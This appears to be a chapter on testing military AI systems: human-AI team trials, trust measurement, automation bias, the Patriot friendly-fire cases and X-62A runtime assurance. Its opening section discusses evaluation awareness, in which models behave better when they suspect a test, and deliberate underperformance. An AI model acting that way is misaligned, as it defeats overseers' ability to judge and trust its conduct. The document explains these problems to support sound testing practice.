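Testing is useful only if a system behaves in the test roughly as it will in use. A language model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, such as a tidy folder or an implausibly convenient password. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Unlike an image recogniser, a model that suspects a test could behave better than it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend.

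A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. It might also have the same suspicion during real work, which would make the test more representative than it looks. But testers cannot assume either. Suppose an agent never misuses its permissions in 500 independent test cases. Testers could normally claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does so in fewer than about 0.6 per cent of cases. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of them, only the other 20 would show how it behaves when it does not. From those 20, testers could claim only that it misuses its permissions in fewer than about 14 per cent of cases where it does not suspect a test, and even that assumes the agent revealed every suspicion.

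When models can recognise tests, the results are least reliable for claims about conduct, such as whether an agent respects its permissions when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. Claims about capability are less affected, because recognising a test does not enable a model to translate a dialect it otherwise could not, although a model could deliberately underperform.

Several methods help a little when an agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. Testers can build cases from real past work, keeping its misspelt file names and irrelevant messages. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in matched cases with stronger and weaker signs of a test. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to suppress the activity associated with suspicion and run the test again, though this may change other behaviour too. Reading the model's written reasoning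 can reveal suspicion, but the lack of any mention does not rule it out.

The brigade can also restrict what the agent can do, so that it relies less on the agent's behaviour. If the agent cannot send messages outside the headquarters, it cannot leak a report by email, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Testers can check this restriction directly by trying to send a message outside the headquarters from the agent's account.

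## Measuring how people perform with an AI system

The second claim in the drone unit's assurance case is that its analysts reject wrong flags and still notice the vehicles the software misses. To support this claim, the unit has to test the analysts and the software together. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) similarly argues that in military command in general, armed forces should consider how well a model fits the people who use it, as well as how reliable it is.

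### The basic experiment

Analysts review a set of video clips without the software, the software processes the same clips alone, and analysts review them with the software's help. Comparing the team with the unaided analysts shows whether the software helps. Comparing the team with the software alone shows whether the analysts correct its errors or merely approve its output. The unit needs this second comparison even though it would never let the software report vehicles without an analyst.

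An analyst who has already seen a clip may remember it, so nobody should judge the same clip twice. If the unit has 20 analysts and 200 clips, it can assign five analysts at random to each of these groups.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clips 1–100 without the software | Clips 101–200 with it |
| B | Clips 101–200 without the software | Clips 1–100 with it |
| C | Clips 1–100 with the software | Clips 101–200 without it |
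| D | Clips 101–200 with the software | Clips 1–100 without it |

Ten analysts then judge each clip with the software and ten without it. Half of the analysts start with the software, so tiredness and practice affect both conditions about equally. Assigning analysts at random makes it unlikely that the keenest all end up in one group. If using the software changes how people search afterwards, the unit should instead keep each analyst in one condition.

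The participants should be the people who will use the system. *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) already requires this in developmental tests of Department of Defense business software. Actual operators must work through whole tasks in a controlled setting so that testers can collect data on how they use the system. ASU News' *Trust, but verify* (2023) describes a civilian example in which officers from three airports tested new features for an AI system that compares travellers' faces with their identity photographs. The officers volunteered, so they may be more comfortable with new technology than their colleagues.

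The clips should arrive as fast as they would on a real shift, with the usual interruptions. An analyst with unlimited time could check every flag, so the trial would not show which checks the analyst skips when busy. The software must also be wrong on some clips, or analysts who accepted all its results would get a perfect score.

### A team that beats the AI but not the analysts

In this invented trial, half of the 200 clips show a military vehicle, and the analysts and the software judge whether each clip shows one. For simplicity, the figures count one analyst's answer per clip in each condition. The software is right on 160 clips.

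| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts its answer | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| Analyst rejects its answer | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

There are only two possible answers, so an analyst who rejects a wrong one gives the right one. The team is therefore right on 152 + 12 = 164 clips, or 82 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the software alone. But analysts without the software are right on 170 clips, or 85 per cent. If the unit had not tested analysts without the software, it would have called the trial a success.

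Calibrated reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so testers need to measure how often people do each. These analysts accepted 95 per cent of the right answers but rejected only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the software is right on a share *p* of clips, and analysts accept a share *a* of its right answers and reject a share *r* of its wrong ones, the team's accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Here the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82 per cent. To match the unaided analysts without rejecting any more right answers, the aided analysts would have to reject 18 of the 40 wrong ones instead of 12.

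Comparing the results clip by clip shows where the loss occurred. Suppose the unaided analysts were right on 136 of the 160 clips that the software got right, and on 34 of the 40 that it got wrong. With the software's help, they then gained 16 correct answers in the first group and lost 22 in the second. Training analysts to recognise the software's typical mistakes might recover some of those 22.

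An analyst who accepts the software's answer may not be relying on it, because they may have reached the same answer independently. Testers can distinguish acceptance from reliance by having analysts record their own answer before they see the software's, and then letting them change it. But this procedure makes analysts think about the problem first, which they may not do on an ordinary shift, so it can make their reliance look better calibrated than it is.

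Speed could still justify the software. If an analyst takes 30 seconds per clip alone, they get through 120 clips an hour, with 102 right and 18 wrong. If the software cuts that to 20 seconds, they get through 180, with about 148 right and 32 wrong. The unit would have to decide whether 46 more right answers an hour are worth 14 more wrong ones.

The 3-point difference in accuracy might also be due to chance, so the unit should calculate a confidence interval that allows for differences between analysts as well as between clips. The 82 per cent figure will not apply on patrol either, because military vehicles are much rarer there than in the trial. The unit should therefore report results separately for clips with and without vehicles. It should also run some sessions in which vehicles are as rare as they are on patrol, because people may search less carefully for something they seldom find.

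### Workload, awareness and taking back control

Accuracy and speed may hold up in a one-hour trial even if analysts are close to exhaustion, so testers also measure workload, usually with a questionnaire called NASA-TLX. After a task, the analyst rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance on scales from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean a heavier load or worse performance. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of these factors, the analyst picks the one that contributed more to the workload. To get the overall score, testers multiply each rating by the number of times the analyst picked that factor, add the results and divide by 15. Many testers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

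The workload score depends on the analyst's memory, and a single score for an hour can hide two minutes when the analyst could not keep up. A fall in workload could mean either that the software saved effort or that the analyst stopped searching the parts of the picture without flags.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. To measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict and blank the screens. They might then ask an analyst how many vehicles were in view, which one was closest to friendly troops and where a convoy would be in two minutes. They score the answers against the simulator's records.

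Testers cannot freeze a real flight, so SAGAT works only in simulation. After a few pauses, participants may start memorising what they expect the next questions to cover. The method also tests memory, and an analyst who cannot recall a truck's position may still know where to find it on the screen.

Testers of self-steering vehicles and aircraft measure how long a person needs to take back control. They should start the clock when the fault begins, and record when the person notices it, when the person acts and when the system is safe again. The drone unit could time analysts this way when testing its requirement that they can switch off the flags within five seconds. An analyst might take a minute to realise that the flags on the screen had frozen, then press the switch in two seconds.

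A fast response can still be wrong, and participants who know that a fault is coming will react sooner than they would during routine work. Average response times can also mislead, because testers may leave out people who never noticed the fault. Testers should report the share of participants who recovered control in the time available, as well as the typical response time.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

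Many studies also measure trust. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, distinguish a technology's trustworthiness from the trust that people develop in it. Users may distrust a reliable system or completely trust an unreliable one.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a short questionnaire that researchers have tested on both military-affiliated and civilian groups. Users rate their agreement with nine statements, four about how well they understand the system and five about how well it performs. Scoring the two sets separately is useful because a user who thinks highly of a system without understanding its limits is likely to trust it too much.

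Questionnaires record how much people say they trust a system, which may not match what they do. An analyst might give the software a middling score and still accept nine in ten of its answers because there is no time to check them. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) compares questionnaires, interviews and observed reliance. It concludes that reliance is the better measure of calibrated trust, but recommends using all three if possible. Interviews can reveal why an analyst rejected a flag, which click logs don't record.

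Trust scores also do not transfer well between studies. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) discusses a different questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, and warns against comparing scores from separate assessments because a study's setting and design can affect people's answers. The drone unit could compare its analysts' scores before and after training, but it should not adopt "at least 4 out of 5" as a pass mark. A higher score is not always better. If the software gets worse and the scores stay the same, the analysts have probably not noticed.

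### The Pentagon's guidance

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook tells developmental testers to examine calibrated trust and human-machine teaming early, to avoid costly rework. For instance, the drone unit might find in a cheap early trial that analysts overlook flags at the edge of the screen. However, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that September, acknowledges that measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

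In May 2024, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) released four test frameworks, including one on human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who operate it. The other three cover model testing, systems integration and operational testing. The human-systems framework describes what a test strategy should consider, but a programme still has to choose its own cases, measures and thresholds. Having a separate framework for human-systems integration makes it harder for a programme to treat a good model score as proof that people can use the system.

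CDAO still listed the framework on its website in July 2026. When the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, it moved its public resources to a new site, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent reports that outside experts have since urged the office to publish as much as it did under its old name. Test teams that use the framework should keep a copy and record which version they followed.

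### The Carnegie Mellon centre

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to fill the gap in methods. At the time, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. In the slides for *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* (2025), Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, outlined plans for the centre to develop measures of trust, run experiments with service members, support education and build ethics and security into the design of systems.

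An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the centre's work on AI-enabled weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report collecting data from 114 soldiers at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live fire |
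| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried out new systems in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or practised with an armed robot |

The researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after exercises, recording them with body cameras and microphones. They based the virtual environment on terrain, scenarios and mistakes they had seen at earlier events, and used it to measure performance and reliance as well as stated trust. In the live-fire event, they assigned soldiers to groups whose drones performed at different levels, which is a good way to test whether trust follows performance. That event ended early when all three drones broke.

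The laboratory's main product was a new trust questionnaire, developed because existing ones relied mostly on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. Soldiers were asked, for example, whether they would prefer AI or a "battle buddy" for actions such as covering fire. The researchers then checked which questions soldiers answered in similar ways. One group of questions expressed trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction to what was expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or combined two questions.

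The centre also published a guidebook in April 2025 on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, an online research note, it covers operators' trust as well as the systems themselves. In August 2025, Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues published *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, a guide to preparing data. The Army team was still analysing its recordings in 2025 and expected future funding to pay for a full interpretation. No finished questionnaire or full set of results appears to be public, so for now the centre's work is more useful as a source of methods than as a standard.

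### Common faults in these trials

Testers often recruit students or office staff because trained analysts are busy, but the results may not apply to analysts. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test bed that logs trust at each step of a task. In its hiring, financial and legal tasks, experts' trust was well calibrated on 35 of 84 steps and non-experts' on 6 of 60. But in the hiring task, experts over-trusted the AI more often than non-experts did. The numbers are small, and the design classed the first step of every session as too little trust. Even so, the drone unit could not safely assume from students' results that its analysts would do better.

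If the software is wrong on 1 clip in 100, a 200-clip trial will contain about two errors. Even if analysts accept both, the true rate at which they accept errors could be as low as about 34 per cent. Adding many more errors would give a more precise figure, but analysts would soon learn to distrust the software. The unit can avoid both problems by showing each of its 20 analysts a different set of 200 clips. At 30 seconds a clip, each analyst works for 100 minutes and sees about two errors, and the unit collects about 40 errors in all. The errors should be real errors from the software, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

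Short trials miss changes that develop as analysts use the software. Analysts may improve as they discover where it fails, or become careless after a month without a serious mistake. They may also lose the skill of searching unaided. The unit should repeat the trial after one month and six months, including the sessions without the software, and keep the original results for comparison. Suppose analysts' unaided accuracy falls from 85 to 80 per cent over six months, while their accuracy with the software rises from 82 to 84 per cent. The software would then appear to add 4 points, although analysts using it would still be less accurate than they were unaided at the start.

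Developers sometimes change the display after the trial because they consider it cosmetic. Suppose they replace thin grey boxes with flashing red ones, and analysts now reject only 6 of the software's 40 wrong answers instead of 12. If nothing else changes, the team will be right on 158 clips, or 79 per cent, which is worse than the software alone. A test of the model would not detect this drop, because the model has not changed. The unit should therefore finalise the display, instructions and training before the trial, and repeat the sessions with analysts if any of them changes.

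## What experiments on human-AI teams have found

In the drone unit's invented trial, analysts did worse with the software than without it. In real experiments, people have sometimes done better with AI and sometimes worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to find out when people and AI do better together than either does alone.

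The researchers searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. These gave 370 comparisons. Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual scores).

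| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against people alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
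| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one of the papers, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. At identifying birds, however, the team did best, scoring 90 per cent compared with 81 per cent for people and 73 per cent for the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, although they did not test this.

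The drone unit's 3-point loss from teamwork would be unusual by this standard. Its analysts scored 85 per cent alone and the software 80 per cent, so the averages would predict a gain. But results differed so much between experiments that no unit should rely on the averages to predict its own results. Showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, made no significant difference overall.

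All these experiments predate today's models. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy more often as AI improves, because AI alone will outperform people at more tasks. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied. There may still be good reasons for a person to decide, such as legal responsibility or conditions that are new to the AI, but a commander should know how much this reduces accuracy.

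### Who follows wrong advice

People with the final say may tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), or to reject the advice despite good reason to accept it (algorithm aversion). In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults, about 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

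Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct.

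People with some background in AI relied on its advice more than people with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and practical experience into one index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to a little knowledge making people overconfident about what they understand.

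Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Among people who did badly in practice, when those with the least AI background changed an answer on the AI's advice, about half of the changes corrected an error and half introduced one. For those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of such changes were corrections.

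Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. But both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent.

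The study cannot establish whether military education explains the cadets' advantage. Cadets did much better in the practice rounds, although they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The cadets were also no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice, and rejecting correct advice was a more common problem than following wrong advice. Some participants may have rejected correct advice because they were confident in their own first answer.

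Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. People should respond this way to good test evidence, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A careless claim that a system is "fully tested" could therefore mislead even conscientious users.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Military planners mostly create options instead of choosing from a list. Vaccaro and colleagues found a small average gain from human-AI teamwork on creative tasks, though it could be due to chance. In 2025, the US Air Force tried newer planning tools in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, worked in Las Vegas with software developers from companies and the Air Force.

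The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first DASH sprint, a two-week event in April. According to Breaking Defense, officials said that crews with the tools handled twice as many problems, such as striking a target or refuelling an aircraft. The tools also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors comparable to people's.

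In the second experiment, six company teams and one military team built software to choose the best available weapon for a target. The developers watched crews work without help, built their tools, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with similar accuracy.

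Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, was more cautious. He told reporters that the AI had produced plans about 400 times faster than staff, but that people would still have to check whether they were all workable (Breaking Defense (2025)). Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives the figures behind that ratio. Staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans (320 seconds each), and the AI took about 8 seconds to write ten (0.8 seconds each). The wait for a full set of plans fell by a factor of about 120.

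Both ratios leave out the time needed to check the plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output, so in practice someone would have to check a small selection and trust the software to choose it.

The third experiment covered whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. Seven teams again took part, with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. The tools produced plans in less than a minute, and experts considered 97 per cent of the best system's plans workable, according to the Air Force's Deb Henley (*Human-machine teaming in battle management*). People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

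This is an impressive result, but it compares the best system with typical people. If all seven systems produced workable plans 90 per cent of the time and judges checked 30 plans from each, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one system scored 29 or 30 by luck. Such luck could not explain most of the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the average system may have been considerably worse than the best.

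Henley's account omits the number of participants and plans, the average for all the systems, the rules for calling a plan workable, and any score for plans that people had revised with the AI's help. One participant called some of the machine's plans "80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point. A commander would most need to know whether crews improved those plans or made some good ones worse. The Air Force could find out by having judges score plans from before and after revision, without telling the judges which were which.

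Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this success with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The organisers of the third DASH experiment saw no hallucinations (invented and irrelevant output), but a plan can be unworkable without containing any, and the experiments involved different tasks and tools. The two accounts of the second experiment are also compatible, because software can be as accurate as people and still produce bad plans if people produce them too.

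Speed is the best-supported benefit. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork in a later experiment. Henley (2026) described similar speed gains from a DASH event that the Air Force reported in September 2026.

### Measuring pilots' trust in flight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme developed AI to fly combat manoeuvres while the pilot on board managed the wider battle. A pilot in that role has to decide how long to look away from the controls. To study trust, University of Iowa researchers flew test pilots in a two-seat L-29 jet with sensors that recorded their physiological responses, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*.

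The contractor SoarTech combined physiological data with records of how pilots used the system to build a model of their trust. Its next step was to compare this trust with what the AI could do (Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*). Unlike a questionnaire after landing, sensors can follow changes from moment to moment, but a pilot's heart may beat faster because of a tight turn rather than distrust. Researchers therefore need to know what the aircraft was doing and where the pilot was looking.

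DARPA also funded a study of an aid that directs the pilot's attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell had participants carry out other combat tasks during manoeuvres, with and without the aid. Participants performed better, trusted the system more and had a lower workload when they used it. The improved performance is good evidence that interface design can help. More trust is welcome only if the aircraft is reliable enough to justify it, so a tester would also want to know whether pilots using the aid noticed more of the aircraft's mistakes.

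### How people and settings failed in the Patriot cases

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the known threat from Iraq, according to the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

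The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. They had little other information because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, the battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They launched the missile within their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

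Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. A missile launched and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In semi-automatic mode, the system would have waited for an operator to authorise the shot.

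John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its review of both cases. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but that this information had not reached operators' training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement.

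The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the largely automatic way crews operated Patriot. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, misclassifying even a tiny share of them could be deadly. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

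An Army briefing in 2003 had also recommended manual operation and avoiding "autonomous fire units" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The phrase probably refers to batteries working without a direct link to headquarters, like the one that hit the Tornado, rather than to machines acting alone.

### Does a human approver make an unreliable system safe?

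Requiring a person to approve each action usually stops some errors, and people often cite this requirement when defending the use of an imperfect system. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the approver performs like the analysts in the drone unit's trial, rejecting 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. The approver lets through 70 wrong recommendations and 855 right ones, so the error rate falls from 10 to 7.6 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent without rejecting more right answers, the approver would have to stop at least 92 of the 100 wrong ones.

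An approver can also make matters worse, as people did when they overruled an AI's correct judgements about hotel reviews. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

Human approval is most useful when the approver has information that the machine lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond the computer's own classification, so their approval of the launch added little protection. Making the machine more accurate does not necessarily make the approver more effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people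 to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

Approval can still be useful. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, and the pilots' attention aid shows that a better interface can improve performance. Kahn and colleagues also point to research that favours displays that make users check the evidence themselves. Giving the AI only the parts of a task it does better than people is a sensible idea, but there is little evidence for it so far. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect size (*g*) was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

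The Army added oversight of Patriot firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses and taught operators to question the computer. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He thought training was still too short and that operators changed jobs before they became truly proficient.

More checking can also defeat a system's purpose. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another hasty launch, but permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley accepts that defence against a mass missile attack may require a high degree of automation, because people could not keep up.

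The drone unit is in a better position than a Patriot crew because its analysts can look at the video behind each flag and usually have more than a minute before anyone acts on a report. The unit should still replace the statement "an analyst checks every flag" in its assurance case with the share of wrong flags that analysts rejected, and the share of missed vehicles they found, while working at normal speed.

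## Running field trials, approving use and retesting after updates

The drone unit now has results for its software, its analysts and the two working together. It still needs evidence that the software works all day on the unit's own equipment, and that the results will hold after the next update. Testers gather this evidence in stages, starting where a failure would do little harm and giving the system more freedom as the evidence accumulates.

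### From simulation to wider use

In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends starting tests with mostly simulated parts and gradually replacing them with real ones. Software for an autonomous fighter might fly a simulated aircraft, then a small, cheap drone, then a modified F-16, and finally the aircraft it will control in service. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful position and speed data. But a stand-in may handle differently from the final aircraft, so some results won't apply to it.

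A cautious plan for an aircraft that flies itself might look like this.

| Stage | What is real | What testers should show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | It completes its task across the planned conditions and responds correctly to simulated faults |
| Hardware tests | The software and its onboard computer | It responds in time and copes with lost sensors, heat and restarts |
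| Range trials | The aircraft, in closed airspace | Live results match the simulator's predictions, and people can always take back control |
| Limited use | Ordinary crews on a few low-risk missions | Crews keep to the limits, and failures stay below the agreed rate |
| Wider use | All approved missions | Monitoring continues, and each new task or region has its own evidence |

For the drone unit, a hardware test could mean playing 12 hours of recorded video through the ground station to check for delays and overheating. Limited use could mean one team working over one valley for a month, while a second analyst searches the same video without the software.

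The Department of Defense distinguishes this kind of testing from experiments, which explore what a system might do but don't certify it. The criteria for success may change during an experiment, so a programme that later counted a successful experiment as a passed test would in effect be setting the criteria after seeing the results.

### The AI-flown X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. In early December 2022, developers from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded AI into it and made several flights over several days. Less than three years earlier, AI from the programme had flown only simulated dogfights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams tested their software in simulation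 and then on flight hardware before each live campaign.

In less than a year, the teams went from installing the AI to flying it in dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. They began with defensive manoeuvres to build evidence of safety. According to Edwards Air Force Base, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

This many changes would normally require long safety reviews, but the X-62A could fly again sooner because it had protection that did not depend on the AI. Its original flight control computer keeps running alongside the test system, and a safety pilot on board can disconnect the test system at any time. Calspan, a contractor on the project, reports in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* that the aircraft can also disconnect the test system automatically if it detects unsafe commands. An official quoted by the Air Force Research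 Laboratory called the design of this "safety trip" system key to faster testing. The team could revise an AI pilot using flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

This arrangement establishes that a new version is safe enough to try, but not that it fights well. Even if one unchanged version had flown all 21 of the X-62A's flights without a failure, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. The software kept changing, so the flights are weaker evidence than that about any particular version.

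The conditions were also easier than combat. *Training Environment* noted in 2025 that the X-62A did not yet combine real-world sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents. DefenseScoop has since reported 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights, in which the aircraft used live infrared data to find its target. Those flights address the sensor gap, but performance against an opponent who jams or deceives the sensors has to be tested separately.

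### Safety limits and fallback control

The X-62A's safety trip is a form of runtime assurance, in which simple, predictable software monitors a more complex system and takes over if that system approaches a limit. The usual design switches abruptly to a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. This is safe but may end the mission. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a smoother method, called Guardrails, on the X-62A.

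The engineers define a safety margin, such as the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its backup manoeuvre immediately, and finds the smallest margin along that path. It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain.

Suppose the minimum altitude is 5,000 feet and the aircraft is diving through 8,000 feet. If a recovery begun now would bottom out at 7,000 feet, the margin is 2,000 feet and the pilot keeps full control. If it would bottom out at 5,100 feet, the margin is 100 feet and the software intervenes. A number between 0 and 1 sets how the software blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces it.

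In September 2024, the team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights with limits on altitude, location and acceleration. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. Fourteen successes alone would be modest evidence, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The result is stronger because the pilot was trying to cause failures and the method has a mathematical proof behind it. But the proof relies on a model of how the aircraft moves, so damage or an unusual load could invalidate it. The flights also did not test Guardrails with an AI pilot.

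Runtime assurance works well for limits that instruments can measure independently, such as altitude. It helps the drone unit much less, because software that could reliably tell when a vehicle label was wrong would itself be a better recogniser. The Department of Defense also warns that the safety boundary can be hard to define and that the monitoring software needs its own testing.

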